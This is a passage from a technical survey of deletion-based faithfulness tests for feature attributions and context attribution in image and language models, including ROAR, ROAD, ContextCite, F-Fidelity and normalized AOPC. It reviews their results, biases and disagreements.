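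With "did" as the rationale, sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 a rationale gets for preserving the prediction exactly. A good sufficiency score therefore doesn't show that the model relied on those words when given the whole question. The paragraph alone may have been nearly enough to produce the answer, in which case many other fragments would have scored just as well. Input reduction searches for fragments that keep the prediction, so it finds more extreme cases than an ordinary attribution method would, but a method designed to optimise sufficiency would search in the same way.

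Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence. Training teaches a network to give confident answers to complete questions, but not to be uncertain about fragments. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced inputs, the average SQuAD fragment grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on complete questions stayed about the same. So two models can have similar accuracy on normal text but very different sufficiency scores.

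Some fragments may still reveal what a model has learned. Feng and colleagues gave SNLI fragments from one network to a second network with a different design, which made the same prediction 81% of the time. Both networks may have picked up the same cues from the data, since other researchers had already shown that a model can learn the SNLI task fairly well without seeing the first sentence. If so, a fragment that looks like nonsense could be a faithful explanation, like the snow in the wolf photographs.

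The experiments also exposed a problem with ranking words only once. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of a single word that had seemed unimportant. A deletion test that follows the original ranking may soon remove words in an order that no longer matches their importance.

### Deleting passages from a language model's context

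Language models often receive documents along with a question, and users may want to know which passages an answer came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues call this problem *context attribution* in *ContextCite* (2024). They look for the passages that caused the answer, which may differ from those that support it. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause a wrong answer without supporting it.

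Their method resembles LIME, but it deletes sentences from the context and predicts the log odds that the language model would produce its original answer. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method needs few deletions. In one example with a 98-sentence context, 32 random deletions were enough, whereas deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test attributions in two ways. The *top-k log-probability drop* removes the k highest-scoring sentences from the context C and measures the effect on the answer R to a query Q:

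$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus \text{top }k,\,Q)$$

With natural logarithms, a drop of 3 means the original answer is about 20 times less likely. The second test, the *linear datamodeling score*, deletes random sets of sentences and adds up the attributions of those that remain. It then measures how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the resulting probabilities, much as sensitivity-n compares sums of attributions with changes in the output.

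The ContextCite paper applied the tests to two language models on question answering and news summaries, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, and found that ContextCite identified the responsible sentences effectively. One of the rival methods deletes each sentence separately and ranks sentences by the resulting drop in the response's probability. When only the top-ranked sentence is deleted (k = 1), no method can score higher than this one, because the test measures the same drop.

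Later methods changed how they compute the scores but kept much of the test. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same top-k drop, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) presents both of ContextCite's tests as existing measures of attribution quality. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) averages the log-probability instead of totaling it over the whole answer. Its reported drops for k = 3 include values as low as 0.107 and as high as 0.994. If the average is taken per token (a word or part of a word), a typical token became 10% less likely at the low value and 63% less likely at the high one. The total drop for a long answer could be much larger, so average and total drops are not comparable. The same paper also has the model write a new answer without the top passages and compares its meaning with that of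 the original.

*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) deletes one sentence at a time and compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just those in the answer. Like the cross-entropy in INSITE, its measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, shows the size of an effect but not its direction.

Running a large model once for every sentence takes a lot of compute, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate the effect of deleting each sentence. It also mentions work that uses deletions as a reward to train models to cite better. After a model has been trained this way, a deletion test is weaker evidence about its citations.

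Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected context attribution to reveal when a model had answered from memory, because the method would then attribute the answer to no part of the context. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can distinguish claims drawn from the context from claims drawn from memory. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim of one kind scores higher than one of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.507 on the one model tested.

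*Cited but Unused* attributes the weak results to redundancy. If another passage or the model's memory can supply the same fact, deleting the passage the model used hardly lowers the probability. This is the (1 OR 1) problem again. Martens and Provost could delete two redundant words together, but editing the context can't delete a model's memory. Removing the whole context deals only with redundancy among the passages, and it did somewhat better, with scores between 0.619 and 0.751.

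## Replacement values, distribution shift and retraining, 2018 to 2026

In a deletion test, a prediction may change simply because the altered input is unlike the training data. Dabkowski and Gal, and Fong and Vedaldi, raised this problem of *distribution shift* in 2017. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much of a test result it could explain.

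ResNet-50, a common image network, classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53% on damaged test photographs, so the remaining pixels held enough information for most of the original accuracy. Of the 76 percentage points that the first network lost, only about 13 reflect missing information, and the other 63 reflect its unfamiliarity with such images.

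### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", gives the network a chance to get used to the damage:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean of each colour channel. Make further versions of the data set with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
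3. For each version, train a new network of the same design from random starting weights.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Train five networks this way and average their accuracies.

A good ranking should make accuracy fall steeply, because the new networks cannot learn from information that has been removed. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. This took a lot of computation, since they had to train five networks on each of 540 altered data sets. The reverse test separated the methods much less clearly.

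They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the class. The formula for an instance is

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if } z>0,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

Here z determines the class, η is noise that all 16 features share, and ε is a small amount of extra noise. The lists a and d contain one fixed number per feature, and only the first four numbers in a are nonzero. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 had been removed.

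They took this as proof that a deletion test without retraining can give a good score to a completely wrong ranking. But the original model did rely on the 12 features. The shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal from z, and the 12 features measure that noise, so a linear model can use them to subtract it from the four informative features. A retrained model can manage without them by comparing the four informative features with one another. The ranking is therefore wrong about which features carry the class, but not entirely wrong about which features the original model used. Retraining shifts the test towards measuring which features carry the class, much as conditional sampling does for Shapley values.

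### Most methods did no better than chance

Hooker and colleagues compared every method with two controls that ignore the model. One ranked pixels at random, and the other used a Sobel filter, a standard formula for finding edges in an image. These were the accuracies after removal of the top 90% of pixels, where lower is better:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
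| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edges | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal on all three collections. Without retraining, they had all appeared to work.

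The last two rows combine several attributions for the same image. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to each of several copies of the image (15 in these experiments), computes an attribution for each copy and averages the results. *SmoothGrad-Squared* squares the attributions before averaging, and *VarGrad* takes their variance. If a pixel's gradient is 2 in one noisy copy and −2 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while the other two give it 4. Plain SmoothGrad did very badly. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.02% after removing the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest, barely below the accuracy on intact photographs.

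The signs of the attributions explain part of the difference. A pixel with a strongly negative attribution ranks last, so it stays in the image and can still help a new network identify the class. Squaring a single attribution moves such pixels to the top of the ranking. This made the basic methods slightly better than random, but it does not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image, but they left the reason for future work.

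### A different model and redundant features

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks rather than that of the original network being explained. Hooker and colleagues accepted this limitation. They argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels very probably informed the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information.

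The second possibility can make a correct attribution fail. Suppose again that the Titanic data record sex in two identical columns and that a model uses only the first. A faithful attribution ranks that column highest. When the column is removed, a retrained model can switch to the second without losing accuracy, so the attribution scores no better than one that names an irrelevant feature. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019), an early paper to use ROAR as a benchmark, describes ROAR as a test of which features matter across the whole data set for a model to learn. That description is fair, but a refused loan applicant asks which features mattered in one decision.

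In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) proposed *Recursive ROAR* to deal with redundancy. It removes a tenth of the words, retrains the model, and uses new attributions from the retrained model to choose the next tenth. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", the first attribution might highlight only "great". Without that word, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", which a faithful method should then highlight. On the artificial data with 16 features, they used a linear model's weights as the attribution. Recursive ROAR, unlike ordinary ROAR, matched the result for the correct order.

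Madsen and colleagues summarise a test in one number. They divide the area between the curves for random removal and for removal guided by the attribution by the largest area they consider possible, which assumes that performance falls at once to its level with every word masked. For example, if accuracy at some step is 80% with random removal and 60% with the attribution, and it is 50% with every word masked, the ratio at that step is 20/30, or 67%. A negative score means that the attribution did worse than random.

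Madsen and colleagues used Recursive ROAR to test four attribution methods on eight data sets, and none was consistently best. On the sentence-pair task SNLI, integrated gradients scored −14% for a recurrent network and 57% for RoBERTa, a larger pretrained language model. A ranking of attribution methods on one model may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on another. Each step of Recursive ROAR also moves further from the original model, because the later attributions explain the retrained models. Madsen and colleagues accept that it evaluates a method for a kind of model and a task, rather than for one trained model.

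### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, because a network can learn from the pattern of the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test paints over the left side of some images and the right side of others. A new network trained on these images can then tell where the object was from which side is painted over. Its accuracy stays high, so the test gives the attribution a low score.

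They describe the problem with *mutual information*, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. If x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask showing which pixels have gone, then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. If every missing pixel has the same reserved colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and cancels none of the second.

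Rong and colleagues tested how much masks reveal about the class by training a network on masks alone, without any pixel values, for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network identified the correct one of ten classes almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Random masks contain no information about the class, so this kind of leakage could help explain why several methods did worse than random in ROAR.

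Retraining tests on text have a similar problem. If an attribution method treats "bad" as evidence of a negative review, the test masks the word in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, such as a review that calls a film "not bad at all". The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues gave this example in 2021 and argued that such leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

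### ROAD: filling gaps from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' solution was to make the missing pixels hard to find. They estimate each one as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot replaced pixels. The network made almost no mistakes when the replaced pixels all had the same colour, and many more when they were filled in with this method.

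The new replacement values changed how the attribution methods ranked. With a fixed colour and retraining, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of four versions when the test removed the most relevant pixels first, but best when it removed the least relevant first. With the new values, it ranked best in both orders. The squared and variance versions, which had done well in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, came third and fourth. Rong and colleagues used smaller images and removed at most half of the pixels in this comparison, so it does not overturn the ImageNet results. But it shows that SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR may depend on the replacement value.

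Retraining also mattered much less with these values. Across eight attribution methods, with the most relevant pixels removed first, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.15 for the fixed colour and 0.84 for the new values. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and named the test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method with ROAD took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network rather than a retrained one.

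Averaging the neighbours has the drawback of restoring some of what the removed pixel showed, and a more realistic filling restores more. Rong and colleagues also tried generative networks, which can invent plausible content for the gaps, but preferred averaging because it needs no second network or training.

### A bias towards blurred attributions

Neither ROAR nor ROAD removes the influence of the mask's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random ways of removing pixels from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One removed single pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle with the same total area. After retraining, the accuracies were:

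| Share of the image removed | Single pixels | One rectangle |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither the rectangle nor the scattered random pixels depend on the network, but by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation because it can hide the whole bird. When isolated pixels are missing, their neighbours usually hold similar information. The methods that did best in Hooker and colleagues' study also removed whole objects, so part of their lead over scattered random pixels may come from the shape of what they removed. Comparing them with random blocks of a similar size would help to show how much.

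Song and colleagues base their main argument on the *data processing inequality*. This theorem implies that processing an attribution, without consulting the model or the data again, cannot add information about the model. Suppose two features are independent coin flips and the class equals the first. One attribution method ranks the first feature higher, and another ranks the second higher. A processing step then moves the first feature to the top of both rankings. For the second method, accuracy after removing the top feature falls from 100% to 50%, which is a large improvement under ROAR. But the processed attribution is always the same, so it no longer contains any information about the model or the method that produced it.

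They then processed real attributions in one of two simple ways, either applying a Gaussian blur or giving each pixel the highest attribution in its neighbourhood. For each benchmark, they made 81 comparisons across three data sets, nine attribution or control maps and three levels of removal. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Using the neighbourhood maximum improved the scores in 74 and 76, respectively. Many of the individual differences were small.

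These counts alone don't prove that the benchmarks are biased. Blurring an attribution adds no information, but it may still improve the ranking of pixels, just as averaging noisy measurements can give a better estimate. The experiment with random rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because the rectangles contained no information about the network. Song and colleagues also measured how much neighbouring pixels differ in each mask. Accuracy was lower for smoother masks, and smoothness accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR results between methods. They recommend reporting smoothness alongside the score.

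Blurring worsened the ordinary deletion score in the 2019 experiments mentioned earlier, but a retrained network can learn to classify images despite scattered missing pixels. ROAD's averaging also fills isolated gaps well, but works less well in the middle of a large gap, where pixels have no intact neighbours. Whether scattered or blurred attributions score better can therefore depend on the test.

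### Training the model for missing words

Another approach is to prepare a model for missing features before anyone explains its predictions. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, recommended this for text, though they disagreed with Hooker and colleagues about why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. If removing a word changes a trained model's prediction, the removal caused the change. Asking how the model would have responded if it had seen such inputs in training means asking about a different model.

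Hase and colleagues object that these explanations may not reflect what a model learned from its data, as people expect them to. They describe a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask symbol and subtracts the new output from the old one. The classifier never saw that symbol while learning about sentiment, so its output for the symbol depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Suppose it gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask symbol 0.50. The attribution is then 0.45. If another training run produced a classifier that gave the symbol 0.90, the attribution would be 0.05, even though both classifiers give "superb" 0.95. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

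They compared five ways to remove words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa. For each, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured the drop in accuracy:

- *Mask symbol*: put the special symbol in place of the word.
- *Attention mask*: leave the word in place but stop the network from attending to it.
- *Zero vector*: set the numbers that represent the word to zero.
- *Deletion*: take the word out and close the gap.
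- *Generated words*: have a language model suggest words for the gaps, and average the predictions over its suggestions.

The first two caused the smallest drops. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors caused drops up to 10.45 percentage points larger than the mask symbol did. With RoBERTa, deletion caused drops up to 4.72 points larger than the attention mask did. Deleting a word without replacing it is therefore not neutral for these models, even though it seems natural when the input is a list of word counts.

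Replacing words with generated ones often lowers accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method does. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar, but that reasoning is weak here because generated words make the input more natural while also adding new evidence. A language model could complete "the film was" with "dull", producing an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. The classifier might then lose accuracy because it classified the new sentence correctly.

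The proposed solution, *Counterfactual Training*, adds a copy of every training example that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method hardly mattered any more.

The training also changed explanations' scores. Hase and colleagues searched random sets of words for those with the highest comprehensiveness, the drop in a model's confidence when the words are removed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the best sets lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points for standard models and 31.6 for the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes a model's confidence to an extreme. Some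 of the difference could also arise because the two kinds of model rely on different words. Either way, a model with better scores on this test is not necessarily easier to explain.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea so that any share of the words could be missing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with half of each batch of examples intact and between 0% and 100% of the words masked in the other half. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall across 16 data sets, but training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge on two artificial data sets.

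There were two checks on whether the preparation had worked. With every word masked, a model can do little better than name the most common class. Ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than that, while the prepared models did about as well. In a statistical test of the networks' internal values, only the prepared models consistently treated masked texts as familiar. Such a test can detect cases where the preparation has clearly failed, but it can't prove that an input is familiar.

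Madsen and colleagues then ran the recursive deletion test without retraining. On film reviews, ranking words by the effect of masking each one scored 171%, and a search for the best order of removal scored 187%. Scores above 100% are possible because a ranking that separates positive from negative evidence can push the model into the wrong class, which is worse than masking everything. When the methods ignored signs, the scores were much closer, with 55% for masking single words, 45% for integrated gradients and 40% for gradients. Methods that mask words also have the advantage here that LIME had in ERASER.

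This approach tests the model that people will use, without training another for each attribution method. But the developer has to prepare the model in advance. An outside auditor who receives a finished model can't do this without changing the model.

### One prepared copy for every method

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the trained model once on inputs with random parts missing. The masks do not depend on any attribution, so they do not reveal the class, and every attribution method can be tested on the same copy. The test then removes a random subset of the highest-ranked features, never exceeding the largest share of the input removed during fine-tuning. With a 10% limit and a 1,000-pixel image, the test may sample from the top 400 pixels but removes at most 100 at a time.

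The available tests differ in which model they examine and how much training they need:

| Test | Model examined | Extra training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | The original | None | Inputs may be unfamiliar |
| ROAR | New models | Several runs per method and removal level | Redundant features and class leakage |
| ROAD | The original | None | Favours blurred attributions |
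| Masked training | The model in use | One longer run | Needs control of the training |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | One run for all methods | The copy may behave differently |

To compare the tests, Zheng and colleagues took an existing attribution method and added increasing amounts of random noise to its output. Less noise should mean a better explanation, so they knew the correct order of the versions in advance. They then measured how well each test recovered it when removing the most relevant features first. On their scale, −1 means that a test recovered the order exactly and 1 means that it reversed it. The column for partial removal gives the results of removing only a random part of the top features, without fine-tuning:

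| Images and attribution method | Plain deletion | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, both plain deletion and ROAR generally ranked the noisier versions above the less noisy ones. Noise makes Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps less smooth, so a bias towards blur would have favoured the correct order. The bias that Song and colleagues found therefore does not decide every comparison. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's failures to class leakage and training difficulties.

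Partial removal alone gave a perfect result in three of the four rows, so much of F-Fidelity's advantage there comes from removing less of the image. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only in the hardest case. On short film reviews, even plain deletion recovered the order perfectly when Zheng and colleagues combined the results across all levels of removal. It is also easier to tell a good attribution from a noisier copy of itself than to choose between two good methods that disagree.

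## Whether deletion tests agree with one another

A deletion test can help someone choose an attribution method only if it ranks the methods in much the same order on other instances and with other reasonable settings. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) checked this with statistics that psychologists use to measure a test's consistency.

### Agreement between images

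Tomsett and colleagues ranked the attribution methods separately for each image and measured how similar the rankings were. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a small network with 86% accuracy. The four methods were the absolute value of the gradient, gradient × input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP that gives only positive relevance. An edge detector, which does not use the network, served as a control.

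They scored each heatmap by AOPC, the average drop in the model's score, after removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each order. A third test correlated each pixel's attribution with the drop caused by removing that pixel alone. They replaced removed pixels with either the data set's average colour or a random colour.

With 10,000 images, the average scores were very precise, but the scores of individual images varied widely. Earlier papers had reported only the averages. To see whether the ranking of the methods also varied, Tomsett and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha:

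$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. With two methods and many images, alpha equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which one of the methods wins. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. In the two-method case, alpha is below 0.65 when neither method wins on more than about 90% of the images.

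These were the values for the four methods without the edge detector, with 100 pixels removed in the first two rows:

| Test | Average colour | Random colour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because its rank varied less than the ranks of the real methods. Agreement also depended on how many pixels the test removed. When the test removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, alpha was 0.19 after 20 pixels and 0.37 after 100.

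A low alpha doesn't make the average ranking wrong. In the two-method case, an alpha of 0.13 would mean that one method ranks higher on 68% of the images, and 10,000 images are more than enough to establish that. But the average ranking would be a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for a particular image. Some of the variation between images may also be real, since a method can explain some images better than others. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network on one task, and present their results as an example of how such tests can be unreliable.

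Later researchers have used the same statistics. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the network differently to raise alpha. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) applies the approach to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty. For most of its metrics, the scores of different attribution methods correlated below 0.5 across instances. The paper describes this as unsurprising for methods that work in different ways.

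### How the settings reverse a ranking

The average ranking in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment also changed with the settings. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input did best if they filled in the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best if they filled in random colours. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking was the same with either replacement. Deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, a control that does not use the network, both ranked above two attribution methods, and gradient × input came last.

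They found two likely causes. Painting the pixels along an edge in the average colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so removing those pixels first does little damage. Heatmaps that resemble edge maps also give low ranks to large areas of uniform colour, which contain little information, so they do well when the least relevant pixels are removed first.

The other cause involves negative attributions, which gradient × input and DeepSHAP give to pixels that count against the class. Both methods rank these pixels last, and removing them should raise the class's score. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the score on those images could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat random removal.

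In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared 40 versions of the deletion test on 100 ImageNet photographs. The versions combined two networks, four patch sizes and five ways of filling the removed patches. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings of the same attribution methods, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. Someone who wanted to promote a particular method could pick the version in which it did best.

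Their example with three methods shows how far the results can differ. The filling came either from other training photographs or from a diffusion model, which generates realistic content for the gap:

| Filling | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training photographs | Least relevant | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
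| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

### Combining both orders

Blücher and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how quickly the model's score falls when patches are removed in random order. Let R be the area under that score curve. When the most relevant patches are removed first, a perfect ranking would bring the area close to 0, so a method can beat random removal by at most R. When the least relevant patches are removed first, a perfect ranking would keep the area close to 1, so a method can beat random removal by at most 1 − R.

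If a filling disrupts the network so badly that R is 0.1, removing the most relevant patches first leaves a range of only 0.1 in which to separate good methods from random ones, and small chance differences can decide the ranking. Removing the least relevant patches first leaves a range of 0.9. With a gentler filling and an R of 0.9, the two ranges are swapped. In the experiments, the differences between methods grew with R when the most relevant patches were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with R when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92).

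R depends on the network as well as the filling, because the same filling can lower one network's confidence much more than another's. The two networks had the same architecture, but one had gone through a more elaborate training procedure. Its confidence stayed high even when patches of the average colour covered much of the photograph, while the other network's confidence fell much sooner.

The proposed solution is to add the gains from both orders, which Blücher and colleagues call the *symmetric relevance gain*:

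$$\text{SRG}=(R-A_{\text{most}})+(A_{\text{least}}-R)=A_{\text{least}}-A_{\text{most}}$$

A_most and A_least are the areas under the curves for the two orders. R cancels, so with any filling a random ranking scores 0 and the theoretical maximum is 1. Samek and colleagues had already used this gap between the two curves to compare fillings in 2015. Across the 40 versions, the combined score reduced the number of different rankings to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate orders, and 0.0005 for the combined score.

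When the test used the combined score, 25 patches per image and a filling based on the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same filling and 0.40 with the average colour. LRP scored 0.35, PredDiff (a descendant of the 2008 prediction difference) 0.33, the gradient 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. Shapley values therefore benefited from sharing the test's filling, but still scored highest without it.

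The combined score may be less stable than these results suggest. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) tested it with 12 attribution methods and ten replacement values, and the ranking still changed with the replacement value. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not included values that remove enough information. Duan, Li and colleagues (*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*) compared eight methods on six network architectures and four data sets, and found that earlier attempts to make the tests consistent did no better than simple alternatives.

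Picard and colleagues show that the dependence exists even in linear models. In the earlier example with two investments, setting the first to zero lowers the predicted capital more, so a deletion test favours gradient × input, which ranks the first investment higher. But if the test adds a random amount of the same typical size to each investment, the second changes the prediction almost ten times as much as the first, and the test favours the plain gradient. The tests disagree because their replacement values measure different effects, not because of R or the order of removal, so combining the orders cannot reconcile them.

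Researchers also disagree about realistic fillings. Blücher and colleagues recommend a diffusion model when a test removes only the most relevant patches first, because the network's confidence stays high for longest with this filling. Picard and colleagues object that if a classifier recognises an animal by the snow around it, a generative model will replace the removed snow with more snow, so the score stays high even though the heatmap was right. For each network, they instead construct a replacement image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer close to zero.

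### Why scores from different models are not comparable

AOPC also depends on how a model combines its features, even if every attribution is correct. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with four models that each take four features. All features equal 1, all four models output 1, and a removed feature becomes 0. Trying every order of removal gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any attribution could reach. (Their average leaves out the initial step, where nothing has changed.)

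| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Normalised score for an AOPC of 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.80 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.64 |
| 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) | 0.325 | 0.600 | Impossible |
| 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄) | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0.18 |

One model relies mainly on a single feature, so removing that feature first causes a large drop in its output. The other spreads its reliance more evenly, so even a perfect attribution scores lower. The worst ranking for an AND model scores higher than the best ranking for an OR model.

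The last column uses the correction that Edin and colleagues propose, which places each score between the two limits for that model and instance:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

With the most relevant features removed first, 1 is the best possible result and 0 the worst.

The limits also differed widely between real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

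Edin and colleagues then normalised the scores of eight attribution methods on models for five data sets and compared the rankings of models and of methods before and after. They used Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the order did not change and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. When the most relevant words were removed first, the correlation for rankings of models ranged from 0.25 on news articles to 0.93 on film reviews. The correlation for rankings of attribution methods was between 0.81 and 0.99, whether the most or the least relevant words were removed first. Normalisation therefore matters most for claims that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare models this way, including Hase and colleagues' comparison of standard and specially trained models.

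Scores still differed between models after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised score of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well, but they did not test this.

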